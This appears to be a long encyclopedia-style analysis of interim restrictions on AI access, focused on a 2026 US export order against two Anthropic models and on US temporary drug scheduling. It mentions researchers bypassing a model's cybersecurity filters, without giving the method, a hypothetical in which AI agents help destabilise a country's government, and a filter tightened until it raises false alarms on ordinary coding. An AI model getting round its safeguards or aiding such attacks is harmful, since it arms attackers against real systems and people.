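# Time limits and research exemptions in interim restrictions on access to AI systems

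## What an interim access restriction is and how it can fail

An interim access restriction limits who may use an AI system while a government or developer assesses a risk or prepares a lasting rule. It can shut out everyone except a few chosen users, or only one group. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, and lifted the order eighteen days later. How well a restriction works depends largely on its end date and its exemptions, which exclude named people, purposes or quantities from the restriction, most often for research or defence against attack. Governments have used both provisions for decades to control drugs, weapons and pathogens. The record in AI is short, and much of it dates from 2026.

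### What a restriction can reach, and what it can take back

A restriction can apply to a model's weights, to use of the model over a network, or to the computing power used to train and run it. The three differ mostly in what the party imposing the restriction can undo later.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes levels of access ranging from models that nobody outside the company can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to models whose weights anyone can download and run. Models at this last level are called open-weight models, and nobody can recall them. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove their copies, which deters many casual users but does not affect copies that people have saved or posted elsewhere. The 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, a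 US Commerce Department agency, gives the example of Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over a decentralised file-sharing network. The developer can still publish fixes, but it cannot make anyone install them. It can also ask people to accept terms before they download. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), such terms have the advantage that the developer vets each user only once, but in practice they often do little to stop unauthorised use or onward sharing.

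A restriction on weights has to come before release, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject. Theft or a leak would have the same effect as release, although the safety report's experts knew of no confirmed public case of either as of December 2025.

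Hosted access means use of a model over a network, without receiving a copy of it, which gives the restrictor far more control than if users had their own copies. *Structured access* (2022), an early paper on the idea, explains that a developer who hosts the model can watch how people use it, block those who break the rules, and change the rules over time. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options into five kinds: blocking particular users, capping how often people may use the model, removing a capability or feature, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. In the paper's imagined case, a developer raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour, and journalists then discover that agents running on the model have helped to destabilise a small country's government. As an interim restriction, the developer restores a cap for everyone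 except safety-critical customers it had listed in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap some months later, after it has identified the culprits and tightened its tracking.

Even a host cannot take back what users have already obtained, such as a piece of code or a list of software flaws. It also cannot restrict access for a particular group of users unless it can identify them. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic could not tell foreign nationals from Americans in June, so it switched the models off for everybody.

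A government can restrict access to computing power by blocking future chip sales or by ordering a data centre to stop renting capacity to a given customer. It has much less control over a chip that has already left the country, and none over the knowledge in a model that someone has finished training. The US has generally required a licence for sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it issued an interim rule on remote use of such chips, as reported in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Computing power also limits who can use models that are already public. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that a large open-weight model may be out of reach for many researchers who lack the machines to run it, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest ones to come mainly from well-resourced actors for the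 same reason. Restricting computing power is about the only way left to limit the use of a published model, but it constrains a university laboratory well before it constrains a rich adversary.

### Who restricts, and why only for a time

Governments impose some restrictions. The US Commerce Department often uses an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs an export licence, and has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia. Developers choose other restrictions themselves. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave access to its Mythos model only to a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government because it thought the model too dangerous for the public. Schemes like this, which give vetted users a more capable or less guarded model, are called trusted-access programmes, and the people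 and organisations they admit are authorised users.

A restriction can also be made by agreement. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a voluntary framework. Developers may give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order disclaims any mandatory licence. Its 30-day cap applies only to the government's early access, and it sets no limit on how long the partners may have a model before the public does.

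In practice, orders, requests and agreements are hard to tell apart. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington, argues that this amounted to licensing because the export controls on Anthropic two weeks earlier were an implicit threat. That is an inference about OpenAI's motives, though a reasonable one. It is clearer that a company can challenge an order in court, whereas a request leaves it with very little to challenge and its customers with even less.

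The main reason to make a restriction temporary is that whoever imposes it does not yet know how large the risk is. O'Brien and colleagues argue that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that users go on finding new ways to get more out of a model afterwards. Waiting also keeps open the choice of whether to release a model's weights, since a release cannot be undone. A pause can let defenders repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. Finally, the safety report's experts put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks, so a permanent ban on one model would soon be holding back something that people could get elsewhere.

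Some also defend doing nothing, mainly on grounds of cost and competition, and others defend a standing rule. A July 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks argued for a permanent body of the kind the June order deliberately avoided, saying that unpredictable pauses push customers towards Chinese suppliers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear temporary power, subject to disclosure, court review and possible congressional override.

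### The terms

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone acts to renew it, so keeping the rule, rather than ending it, requires a decision. A restriction can instead end when a condition is met, but then someone has to judge when that happens. For example, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a non-binding state report of November 2026 proposes emergency halts that officials would rescind once the imminent danger had passed. The word "interim" in a rule's title does not mean the rule has an end date. A US interim final rule is called interim because it takes effect before the agency has considered public comments.

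An exemption applies to everyone who fits its description, while a licence is official permission, given case by case, to do what the restriction otherwise forbids. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law-firm briefing, describes both in the November rule on chips. Exporters need a licence to supply certain data centres, but data centres that provide the restricted customers with computing power only for commercial recommendation tools are exempt. The rule also gives data centres that already serve such customers a grace period of 90 days to get a licence. A grace period is the time between the announcement of a rule and the day people must comply. Grandfathering goes further and lets people keep or continue using what they held before the rule began.

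Substitution occurs when users switch from the restricted item to a similar one that the rule does not cover. This is legal. Diversion occurs when an item or access passes from a permitted user or purpose to a forbidden one. US authorities suspect diversion in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under criminal investigation since 2025. Megaspeed told NPR that its business is lawful. Diversion can also happen without a second party. For example, a hospital's security team diverts its vetted model if it uses the model against someone else's network.

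### How the end date and the exemption go wrong

The argument for an end date is that a restriction can easily stay in place after the reasons for it no longer apply. The people it burdens may be scattered or foreign, the officials who run it are blamed if they lift it and harm follows, and no one is required to review it. An end date requires a review and lets users plan.

An interim restriction can expire too early, before the assessment is complete or the lasting rule is ready. It can also expire too late, after other models have caught up and the restriction delays only people who follow the law. Or officials can keep renewing it on the old evidence until it is effectively permanent. A longer term fixes the first problem but worsens the second, so no expiry date is safe on its own.

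There is a strong case for exemptions, because a capability that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps the owner fix it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three groups with a claim to access: governments, independent evaluators who test the models, and defenders who use them to repair their own systems. Tse and colleagues observe that some research on how models work internally requires the weights themselves, not just access through a programming interface.

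An exemption fails when it admits the wrong people, and unclear criteria make this likely. *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* (The Information, September 2026) described companies' uncertainty over the administration's "trusted partner" programme. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly admitting one party's national committee before an election and leaving out the other's. An exemption can also leave out people it ought to cover. US officials had asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, access before release. They dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Reuters, 2026), which relays the Telegraph's report.

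Access for the wrong purposes is harder to prevent, because a defender and an attacker may send a model exactly the same request. Vetting establishes who someone is, but it is much less useful for predicting what they will do later.

### Five tests for judging a restriction

1. How much delay did it gain? Suppose the restriction starts on the day a capability first appears and lasts T months, and that an equally capable model becomes available to anyone after L months. L is the capability lag. A determined misuser then waits, at most, for the smaller of T and L. If T is twelve and L is eight, the last four months burden legitimate users and hold back nobody who is willing to switch. The delay is also worth only what people did with it, such as the flaws they patched or the tests they finished. L is the hard number. RUSI's analyst calls the usual estimates widely cited but open to challenge,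 and thinks closed models still keep the deepest skill at exploiting software flaws, so the lag for one dangerous capability may be longer than the lag on general benchmarks. The advice to government in NTIA's report, as listed in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, was to measure it.

2. What did users switch to? For malicious users one alternative is enough: a single developer releasing an equally capable model without limits undoes everyone else's restraint, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* has it. Ordinary users switch too, and may not come back. RUSI's example is Singapore, whose national programme builds on Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba. That choice had other causes besides American restrictions, which is the usual difficulty with this test. A rule can also write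 the alternative into its own text, as the White House vetting plan would if, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported, it leaves those models out.

3. How much leaked through the exemptions? Known cases are a floor, and how close the floor is to the truth depends on what the exemption handed over. A host has records of what its authorised users did. Once a developer has given out weights, Tse and colleagues point out, it can no longer trace their use, so an absence of reported diversion tells a reviewer almost nothing.

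4. What did it cost legitimate users? The count should include people who could not work, research that stopped, and defenders who went without. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government over the June order because its Canadian staff had lost their tools. In the imagined case from O'Brien and colleagues, safety-critical customers missing from the advance list had to discuss falling back on other systems in the middle of an incident. For published weights the cost may be nearly the whole effect. The reporter Tony Peng, whom Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes, says that weights spread worldwide in minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. The article's own position is that safety reviews have no teeth unless a ban stands behind them.

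5. What stood in its place afterwards? It may be a lasting rule, a voluntary arrangement, nothing, or the same restriction again. The answer bears on all the other tests, because a delay that ends with no better protection than before has mostly moved the risk to a later date. After the June restrictions the successor was the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that the administration had still not published it, which left open even the question of which models it covers.

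## The eighteen-day US restriction on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the June order to Anthropic was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order had no end date and, for its first two weeks, no exemption, so it is a useful case of what happens when a government leaves out both.

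### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version and had filters that block risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's trusted-access programme for defensive security work. People often confuse Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic gave to about 50 Glasswing partners in April, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

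The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. That included people living in the US who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, among them some of Anthropic's employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

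Anthropic's other models remained available. Lutnick's letter did not mention Mythos Preview, and some Glasswing partners kept using it. The security company Dragos and the network-equipment maker Cisco confirmed this, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation to join Glasswing but learned on the day of the order that it would not get access.

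Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued until Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. The letter dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

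The second letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place, so for four days selected companies could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the version built for the public remained unavailable. Under the letter's wording, Anthropic's foreign engineers could work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed extending access to other partners in the US and abroad.

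| Dates in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | Listed US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations |

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations is narrower and allows Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company that it needs a licence when there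 is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

An is-informed letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement at once, without publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often as a step towards a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was far broader. It used a provision about the military intelligence of a few countries to require a licence for every foreigner, from Canadian software developers to Russian intelligence officers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says there is no precedent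 for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

The interim-controls power also comes with procedural requirements. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, on their reading, section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before it identifies a technology as subject to control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). That may be a sufficient answer under section 744.22(b), but it is less clearly sufficient under the statute the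 members were asking about.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law was built around things that cross a border. Fable 5 was available only through hosted access. In such a case, Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, access to a capability crosses the border rather than possession of a technology.

Under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The dispute is over what counts as a release. In Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the argument against Commerce starts from a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Fable 5 users get answers to their questions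 but never see the model's weights, design or code.

In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also consistently held that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. It was still a bill in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. Critics of the June order infer from the bill that BIS lacks this power now. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes pass a law simply to settle a doubt.

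Commerce's most promising reply concerns distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. With enough access, this starts to resemble possessing the original model, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat session one. The analogy fits the text of the regulation, but it does not address how difficult extraction is in each case, which a security official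 would want to know.

Rozenshtein suggests another legal theory, in which a dangerous answer from a model might itself be an export, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory would fit the government's worry much better. But Lutnick's letter named the two models, not kinds of answer, and identified no controlled items that the answers would help anyone build. To justify cutting off all foreign users on this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

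The law is clearest for the weights, which are the technology itself. A control on them would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would have applied mainly to foreign employees who handle the weights, and Rozenshtein points out that those employees might be the people needed to fix the problem.

BIS's November rule on remote access avoids most of the difficulty because it controls the chips sent to data centres, and chips physically cross borders. It also removes an unenforced Biden-era control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

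### No end date and no conditions for lifting

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need licences "until further notice", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but he did not say what Anthropic would have to do, or what officials would have to find, for the requirement to end. The four House members asked for those conditions, the timetable and the name of whoever would decide.

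The letter of 26 June set no end date either. Everything it did not exempt stayed restricted, again "until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026).

The grounds for lifting the controls became public only when Lutnick lifted them. He attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). His letter also cited commitments from Anthropic, and he reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if the company broke them or circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer suing over the order, complains in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promised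 no notice, hearing or appeal. Its account of the terms it quotes is accurate.

The order had no sunset clause and ended because both parties were under pressure to settle. Rozenshtein observed on 15 June that Anthropic wanted a quick settlement, and that the government did too, because a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the American industry. A smaller developer with fewer customers could not have counted on the government being under that pressure. The Atlantic Council's analysis proposes that emergency orders expire after thirty days unless officials renew them with new evidence, so that they cannot become an "open-ended bargaining chip". A thirty-day limit would not have shortened the eighteen-day restriction, but Anthropic and its customers would have known the longest they might have to wait, and the government's bargaining position would have been weaker.

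### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Lutnick gave no facts to support this. Most of what is known about the government's reasoning comes from current and former officials speaking elsewhere, and their accounts differ.

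David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, and that the weakness was serious enough that it could give users a working cyber weapon. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of pleading. Semafor reported a separate concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications provider.

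These concerns call for different remedies. One is to improve the filter on Fable 5, and the other is to end a doubtful partner's access to Mythos. An order barring all foreigners from both models suited neither concern well, but it was quick and did not require agreement on which concern mattered more.

Kessler defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the alarm with the White House, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would not confirm or deny the report. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another Commerce Department body, which tests AI models. He also said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed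 outside the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, which supports doubts that the framework is really voluntary.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic argued that the bypass had revealed nothing special. It tested other models on the flaws that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find, and reported that several less capable models found them too, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce such code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's view, the technique had got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that its filters block only as a precaution.

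This account comes from an interested party. Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests and published the result a few weeks after filing for a stock-market listing. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that also called the threat overstated. Their view carries some weight, but the letter does not replicate the test.

Anthropic's results, even if right, cover only what the bypass had produced so far. The government could reasonably worry about what else a bypass might produce, because Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed none of those stronger abilities and that nobody had found a general bypass by 30 June. Its evidence for the first claim is good, but the second proves little only three weeks after release,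 and the company concedes that making a model fully proof against bypasses is probably impossible.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, it is awkward for the government, since Kessler had named CAISI as the body responsible for assessing such risks. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and the government published no evaluation that outsiders could use to check either side's claims.

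### What changed before the lifting

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers for dangerous content, to recognise the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists bypasses in general. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic had already set its existing filter to be more cautious than in any earlier launch. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

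Anthropic also made commitments to the government. Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three: to detect and deal with security risks, to work with officials on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its announcement, Anthropic also offered early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for government testing. According to Spencer Fane, the specific terms have not been disclosed.

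Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of a bypass. Its proposed criteria are how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A shared scale would have helped in June, when the two sides could not agree whether the problem was serious. But the first criterion is also the argument Anthropic made in its own defence, and the June bypass would score low on it.

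The order was based on nationality, but none of these changes addressed it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear, on the day the restrictions were lifted, how Anthropic had dealt with access by foreign nationals. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide, and Anthropic's announcement describes no check on their identity.

### The rule-of-law case and the Legion lawsuit

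Critics objected mainly to how the government acted. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. A secret letter with no published standard gives other developers nothing to plan around and makes it hard to rule out that the government is acting on a grudge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models, and courts have since split on whether that was lawful. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

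There is some evidence against the grudge theory. Only two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone. The need for speed is a stronger argument against the theory. A public rule takes months, and a government cannot wait that long if it believes anyone with an account can use a dangerous tool. But speed does not explain why the order stayed secret or why it had no conditions. The Atlantic Council's analysis proposes that officials write down their finding of harm before ordering a suspension and send it to Congress within 48 hours, which would take little time compared with two weeks of negotiation.

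The restriction drew complaints of unreliability abroad. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that the EU negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it days after Anthropic offered it. It adds that cutting off allied safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis.

Legion LegalTech, the San Jose company whose Canadian developers had lost access, challenged the order in the federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as reported in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the judge to strike down the order, arguing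 that it went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, among other grounds summarised in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has placed outside the president's emergency economic powers.

Legion dropped the suit after it regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the case did not settle the argument about exports. A restriction that lasts a few weeks is hard for courts to review because the plaintiff no longer has a reason to continue once access returns. The government can then use the same theory again.

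### The case under the five tests

The order caused a delay of eighteen days at most. If Anthropic's comparison is right, weaker models on the market could already do what the bypass had exposed, so the order delayed nobody. Other models probably needed more than eighteen days to match the stronger skills of the underlying model, so the order could have delayed access to those skills for up to its full length if someone was close to reaching them through Fable 5. Neither side has shown that anyone was. The new classifier is a more tangible gain. Sacks says that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness when asked. If so, the order achieved something that a request had not, though Anthropic disputes that the weakness was serious.

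Customers could most easily switch to another Anthropic model, since the order covered only two. Some Glasswing partners could fall back on Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of software flaws in testing. Foreign users could also turn to Chinese models, and Anthropic found that models including Kimi K2.7 could match Fable 5 on the reported flaws. How many customers left for good is unknown, and eighteen days may have been too short for many to rebuild their products around another supplier.

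Leakage through the exemption is almost impossible to test in this case. The exemption covered named American institutions using a hosted model, which is about the easiest kind of access to monitor, but it ran for only four days before the restriction ended. The suspicion about a partner with ties to China arose from Anthropic's earlier choice of partners, so it is not evidence about the government's list.

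The order did considerable harm to legitimate users, though it lasted only eighteen days. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, including Americans, whom the order did not target. Security researchers lost a tool they use to find flaws before attackers do. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, so the order stopped independent testing of the systems whose safety was in question. An exemption for evaluators and Anthropic's own staff, written on the first day, would have avoided some of this harm at little risk. The government took two weeks to write one, and it did not cover Fable 5.

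After the restriction ended, a stricter filter and a set of commitments whose details are private remained in place, and the government claimed the right to act again. There was no general rule, and Lutnick's letters gave customers no right to notice. Spencer Fane now advises companies that build on AI models to cover government shutdowns in their contracts, including who pays and how quickly the supplier must move them to another model.

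## Choosing what the restriction covers

The June order named two Anthropic models and restricted only foreign users' access to them. Anyone who drafts an interim restriction has to choose which systems and which users it covers, usually before anyone has finished assessing the risk. Those choices affect how quickly the restriction can take effect and what people will use instead.

### Items, classes and users

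A restriction can name particular items, such as two models or one drug. Officials can write it in days, because they need evidence about only those items, and everyone can tell whether the rule applies to what they have. But it leaves out other items that can do the same thing. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, the June order had this weakness from the start.

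A restriction on a class or capability applies to anything with a given property, such as a chemical structure or a level of computing performance. It can cover things that nobody has made yet, so a seller cannot avoid it by changing one detail. It takes longer to write because someone must decide which property matters and how to measure it. It also covers harmless things that share the property, and a manufacturer who knows the definition can design a product that falls just outside it.

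A restriction on users or uses leaves the item on sale but limits who may have it or what they may do with it. Officials can write one quickly if they already know whom they are worried about. It is harder to enforce because someone has to check identities or monitor use, and it fails mainly when the item is diverted to excluded users or prohibited uses. Excluded users can also turn to suppliers outside the government's control.

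| Boundary | What officials need before they can write it | Usual way around it | Who loses out needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named item | Evidence about one item | Substitution by something similar | People who used that item properly |
| Class or capability | A definition and a way to test against it | Products designed to fall outside the definition | Users of harmless members of the class, and people who study them |
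| User or use | A way to identify users or observe uses | Diversion through someone who is allowed access | Legitimate users who cannot prove who they are or what they are doing |

Most real rules combine these, as the June order did.

### Temporary drug control in the United States

American drug law shows the problem with restricting items by name when people keep inventing new ones. The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules, of which Schedule I is the strictest. Adding a drug permanently can take years, because the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) must get a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department, weigh eight factors and offer the public a hearing.

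Since 1984, a faster procedure in the same Act, 21 U.S.C. 811(h), has let the Attorney General temporarily place a substance in Schedule I to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The DEA uses this power on the Attorney General's behalf. It must give at least 30 days' notice, tell the health secretary and consider any comments the secretary makes, but it weighs only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health. The order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by one year if proceedings for a permanent listing are under way. Until 2012, the order lasted one year and could be extended by six months. Courts cannot review the order directly, but the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that defendants can challenge it when prosecuted under it.

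For decades the DEA used its temporary scheduling power on one substance or a short list at a time. In March 2011 it temporarily scheduled five synthetic cannabinoids, chemicals that imitate the effects of cannabis, and by May 2013 it had done the same for three newer ones. It took the same approach to variants of fentanyl, a very strong opioid that doctors use as a painkiller. Chemists can alter the fentanyl molecule in many places and keep some of its effect, and each altered version was legally a new substance. Between July 2015 and early February 2018 the DEA issued temporary orders on more than a dozen of these variants.

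On 6 February 2018 the DEA changed its approach and temporarily placed all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. The order covered any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five listed kinds of structural change, unless another schedule already listed it or the Food and Drug Administration had approved it. In theory the class has thousands of members, most of which nobody has ever made. The DEA did not need to show that each one was dangerous.

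The United States already had a looser rule against near copies. The Federal Analogue Act of 1986 treats a substance as a Schedule I drug if it is "substantially similar" to a scheduled drug and intended for human consumption. Prosecutors have to prove both points in each case, so the law gives little certainty in advance. The intent requirement also encouraged sellers to label products for research only. The 2018 definition removed both questions for near copies of fentanyl, since a chemist can tell from the structure alone whether a substance is covered.

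The DEA's authority for the class order was due to expire in February 2020. Making the class permanent by the ordinary route would have required a scientific evaluation of substances that mostly did not exist. Congress instead extended the order, first until May 2021 and then repeatedly, often in spending bills. One extension in early 2022 lasted about three weeks. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed on 16 July 2025, made the class a permanent part of Schedule I and simplified registration for some researchers. By then the temporary restriction had lasted nearly seven and a half years, although the power used to impose it allows three at most.

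The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the class order in *Synthetic Opioids* (2021). It reported that law-enforcement encounters with fentanyl-related substances fell by almost 90%, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. Officials thought the class order had removed the incentive to keep inventing new versions, which is plausible because a new version no longer gave sellers time before a ban.

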